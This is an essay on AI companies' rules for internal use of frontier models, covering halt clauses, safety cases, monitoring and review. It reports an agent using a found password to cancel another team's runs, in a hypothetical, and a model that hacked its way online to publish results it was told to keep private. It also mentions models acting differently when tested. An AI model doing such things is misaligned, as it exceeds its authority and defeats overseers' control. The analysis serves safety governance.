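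Of the three companies' thresholds, Anthropic's best describes risky internal use because it includes access and reliance as well as ability. But a report doesn't prevent anyone from using a model. The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | Models covered | Before use | During use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High in cybersecurity, if the internal deployment is large-scale | Safeguards against misalignment | Oversight can be one of the safeguards |
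| OpenAI, for Astra | Astra and similar models | An alignment evaluation that can block use | Monitoring of actions and reasoning |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Frontier models | A safety review | Monitoring of all internal deployments that use tools |
| Google DeepMind, since September 2025 | Advanced abilities in machine learning research, if the internal deployment is large-scale | A safety case review | Not covered in the announcement |
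| Anthropic, February 2026 | Capable systems with heavy use and sensitive access | A strong argument, as a recommendation | Reports on abilities, monitoring and risk |

### Safety cases for training, and what they leave out

A safety case applies only "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). A company might therefore have a sound case for using a model internally to run experiments in a sandbox but none for letting the same model edit live code.

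*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines development as designing, training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards, and defines deployment broadly enough to include applying a system to real-world tasks. Under these definitions, the several hundred engineers in the earlier example are deploying their model, even though no customer can use it. The paper argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and suggests that safety cases could also inform decisions about internal deployment.

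The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines cover only RL training. Under them, the company should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, measure whether the model can tell that it is being tested, and set limits on this ability that would block further progress if exceeded. It should store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and have an alert system that calls someone on duty and automatically pauses a run before the model can cause harm.

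OpenAI considers full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

Some of these practices would work just as well for internal use. A company could keep the same unalterable records of its coding agents and pause them automatically. The evidence from training is harder to transfer, because a model that behaved well in a sandbox has not yet had access to employees' messages or the company's infrastructure.

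OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains why more tests would only partly solve this problem. A company can't test a model in every situation it might encounter, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In one study, models that often reasoned about how they were being assessed respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised OpenAI, because a model might be expected to behave better when it knows someone is checking. Models with better test results still tended to behave better in real use. A review before internal use can therefore help a company choose between models, but it is much less reliable for showing that a particular model is safe.

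### One research agent under both kinds of rule

A company rates its model High in cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and the latest tests put the model just below Critical in both. Twenty researchers want to use it as an autonomous research agent. They plan to run 500 copies overnight, with permission to edit training code, start experiments on the main computing cluster and read internal messages.

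If the company has only OpenAI's halt clause, the researchers can begin at once, because the model is not Critical. A forecast that it will soon become Critical would require more safeguards during development, but not a halt. OpenAI's separate rule for High models might require safeguards against misalignment, depending on whether twenty people running 500 agents count as "large-scale". If the model were High only in self-improvement, the table in OpenAI's framework would require just security controls, even though the agents would be doing research.

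A rule on internal use would make the researchers wait for a review. The reviewers might decide that the model's alignment tests don't justify everything the researchers asked for. They could allow 50 agents to run experiments on a separate cluster and suggest changes to the code, which would need a person's approval. The researchers would get much of what they wanted, but later and with more interruptions.

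On the ninth night, one agent runs out of computing time. It finds another team's password in a configuration file and uses it to cancel that team's experiments. The other team loses a day's work, and nothing leaves the company.

| Stage | Halt clause only | Internal-use rule only |
|---|---|---|
| First day | All 500 agents can start, with whatever permissions a manager grants | Work in a sandbox can start; everything else waits for a review |
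| After the review | No review required | 50 agents start with limited permissions |
| After the incident | Agents and training continue | All the agents stop until the company has investigated and reviewed their access again |
| If new tests find the model Critical | Training stops; agents stop only if they are helping to improve this model | The approval lapses, because the model's rating has changed; training can continue |

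The incident wouldn't trigger the halt clause, because anyone can use a password left in a file, so using one shows no new hacking ability. But the model exceeded its authority to finish a task, and under a rule on internal use, its willingness to do that can be a reason to stop using it. That rule would not stop the company from training the model further, even after a Critical rating.

### When OpenAI took its own model away from staff

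OpenAI faced a similar problem in 2026 with an unreleased model designed to work independently for long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had not detected. In one case, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the model was told to keep its test results private but hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

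OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company suspended employees' access and used the failures to build new tests. It then improved the model's alignment, began monitoring its actions throughout a task, and gave users more ability to see and control what it was doing. The company restored limited access only after taking these steps. It could do all this without finding that the model had reached a capability threshold.

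The episode supports having rules on internal use, but it also shows the limits of reviewing a model beforehand. OpenAI's tests missed these failures, so the important decisions were to limit access at first and to suspend it when problems appeared. OpenAI made both decisions voluntarily. According to Transformer, no law required it to take the model away from staff, and the company disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

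Mowshowitz praised the pause but doubted that the repairs would be enough. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, he argued that if a model will get around its instructions whenever that helps it finish a task, catching each attempt is not a lasting solution, because the model will get better at evading them. Fixing failures one at a time could leave the cause in place, so a rule on internal use should also specify when the company will not restore access, for example if the same kind of failure returns after a repair.

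### Delays to safety research

Rules on internal use could slow safety researchers, who often need the most capable model and have to put it in difficult situations. OpenAI's stricter requirements did stop people from working in August 2026. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said of the time needed to meet them, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Monitoring also uses computing power.

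The burden of these rules grows with the amount of internal use. According to Transformer, OpenAI disclosed in July that the share of its computing power devoted to writing code internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. If people had to review each project, they would soon have a long queue.

OpenAI's three stages avoid part of this problem, because researchers can study a model in a sandbox before it passes the review for internal deployment. An exception based on where the work takes place is also harder to abuse than one for "safety research", because a team could describe almost any experiment as safety research but couldn't easily describe a live company system as a sandbox.

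Some useful research would still have to wait. OpenAI discovered its long-running model's failures only because employees were using it, and observing real use is one of the company's main ways of measuring alignment. A developer could allow a small trial with few permissions before a full review. That would be slower than giving everyone access immediately, but it would usually interrupt safety research less than halting all use.

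### Rules that the company can rewrite

A company can revise its rules on internal use as easily as its halt clause. OpenAI's November account may be even easier to change, since it isn't part of the framework. OpenAI also expects its September guidelines to evolve. Legal duties on internal use do little to prevent such changes, because they mostly require a company to describe its own approach.

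This objection is right about the rules' formal strength, but in practice they may still be harder to abandon than a halt clause. A company can go for years without applying its halt clause, so few people would notice if it were dropped, whereas employees would notice if a review they went through every month disappeared. The reviews and monitoring would also leave records that outside assessors could examine. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo Research is testing the claim, among others, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

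The company would also face less pressure to break a rule if each decision were less disruptive. Refusing one team internet access disrupts the company less than stopping its most important training run. But a company can weaken a detailed rule gradually, by allowing a few more agents or accepting a slightly worse test result. Each change would attract less attention than withdrawing a promise to stop. Publishing the number of exceptions would make this gradual weakening easier to detect without revealing what the teams were working on.

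### Permission to do what a halt would forbid

A more serious worry is that a rule on internal use could let staff continue when they ought to stop. If "development" is read broadly, a halt would force the several hundred engineers to stop using their model. Under a separate rule, they could keep using it if it had passed a review. Meta made a similar change when it replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" at its highest level.

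Employees used Astra as a coding agent before its release. OpenAI found it better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor, so a review that considered only alignment would have missed a reason for caution. A prohibition on internal use would not have depended on how OpenAI weighed these results.

But the objection depends on the halt clause already forbidding the use. On its most plausible reading, OpenAI's clause does not stop employees from using a Critical model for ordinary work, so a rule on internal use would take away little protection. The danger is greater if the company has clearly extended its halt to internal use. It could then prevent a conflict by stating that approval for internal use never overrides a halt and expires when the model, its permissions or the number of agents changes significantly.

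### Combining the two

A company could apply rules on internal use below the Critical level and halt both training and use at Critical. OpenAI already accepts part of this approach. According to eWeek, Glaese said OpenAI's requirements for safe development "vary with the level of risk that we see". The table shows one way to combine the rules and the halt, using OpenAI's levels along with practices that companies have adopted or proposed.

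| Level | Internal use | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Any new frontier model | Starts in a sandbox; needs a review before practical work and monitoring afterwards | Continues with structured safety documentation |
| High in any category, including self-improvement | Needs a safety case for large-scale use, limits on agents and permissions, and automatic pauses after serious alerts | Continues with a safety case |
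| Critical | Stops, except for listed safety and security work in isolated environments | Stops, except for listed safety work |

To end the halt, the company would have to implement and test its safeguards, not just specify them. Meta currently sets the same condition for continuing to develop a critical model. In the earlier case, the 20 researchers could start with a limited number of agents, lose access after the incident and regain it after a new review. If the model then turned out to be Critical, the company would stop both its training and the researchers' agents, but a few people could continue testing the model in isolation.

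Extending the halt to internal use would matter most for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's clause could stop a Critical model's training but still let the company use the model to help build its successor. The extended halt would prohibit that use too.

Following this rule would be very disruptive. If OpenAI had applied it to Astra and treated the model as Critical as soon as it could not rule out that level, most internal use would have stopped on 7 August. Employees could not have used Astra as a coding agent until OpenAI had tested its safeguards, and the company would have had to wait longer to learn how the model behaved in real work. OpenAI says internal deployment helped it design the protections for customers, so it would probably have had to delay the release or rely on other evidence.

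A stricter halt would also give assessors a stronger reason to avoid a Critical rating, as Karnofsky warned about Anthropic's old policy. A company could keep describing a model as just below Critical for months. The combination partly addresses this, because a model rated High would already need a safety case and limits on its use. Letting serious behaviour trigger the halt without a change of rating would also help. For example, if a model got around its restrictions again after a repair, the company would stop using and training it while looking for the cause.

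Companies would still have to decide how much evidence is enough. On 1 December 2026, InfoCom reported that OpenAI had found models harder to monitor as they improve, and so wanted the criteria for passing the first of its proposed industry-wide capability limits to focus on whether people can monitor a model. A company could apply the same criterion to internal use and refuse to widen an agent's permissions if its monitors had become less reliable. By that standard, Astra's better alignment results alone would not have justified giving it more access than GPT-5.6 Sol.
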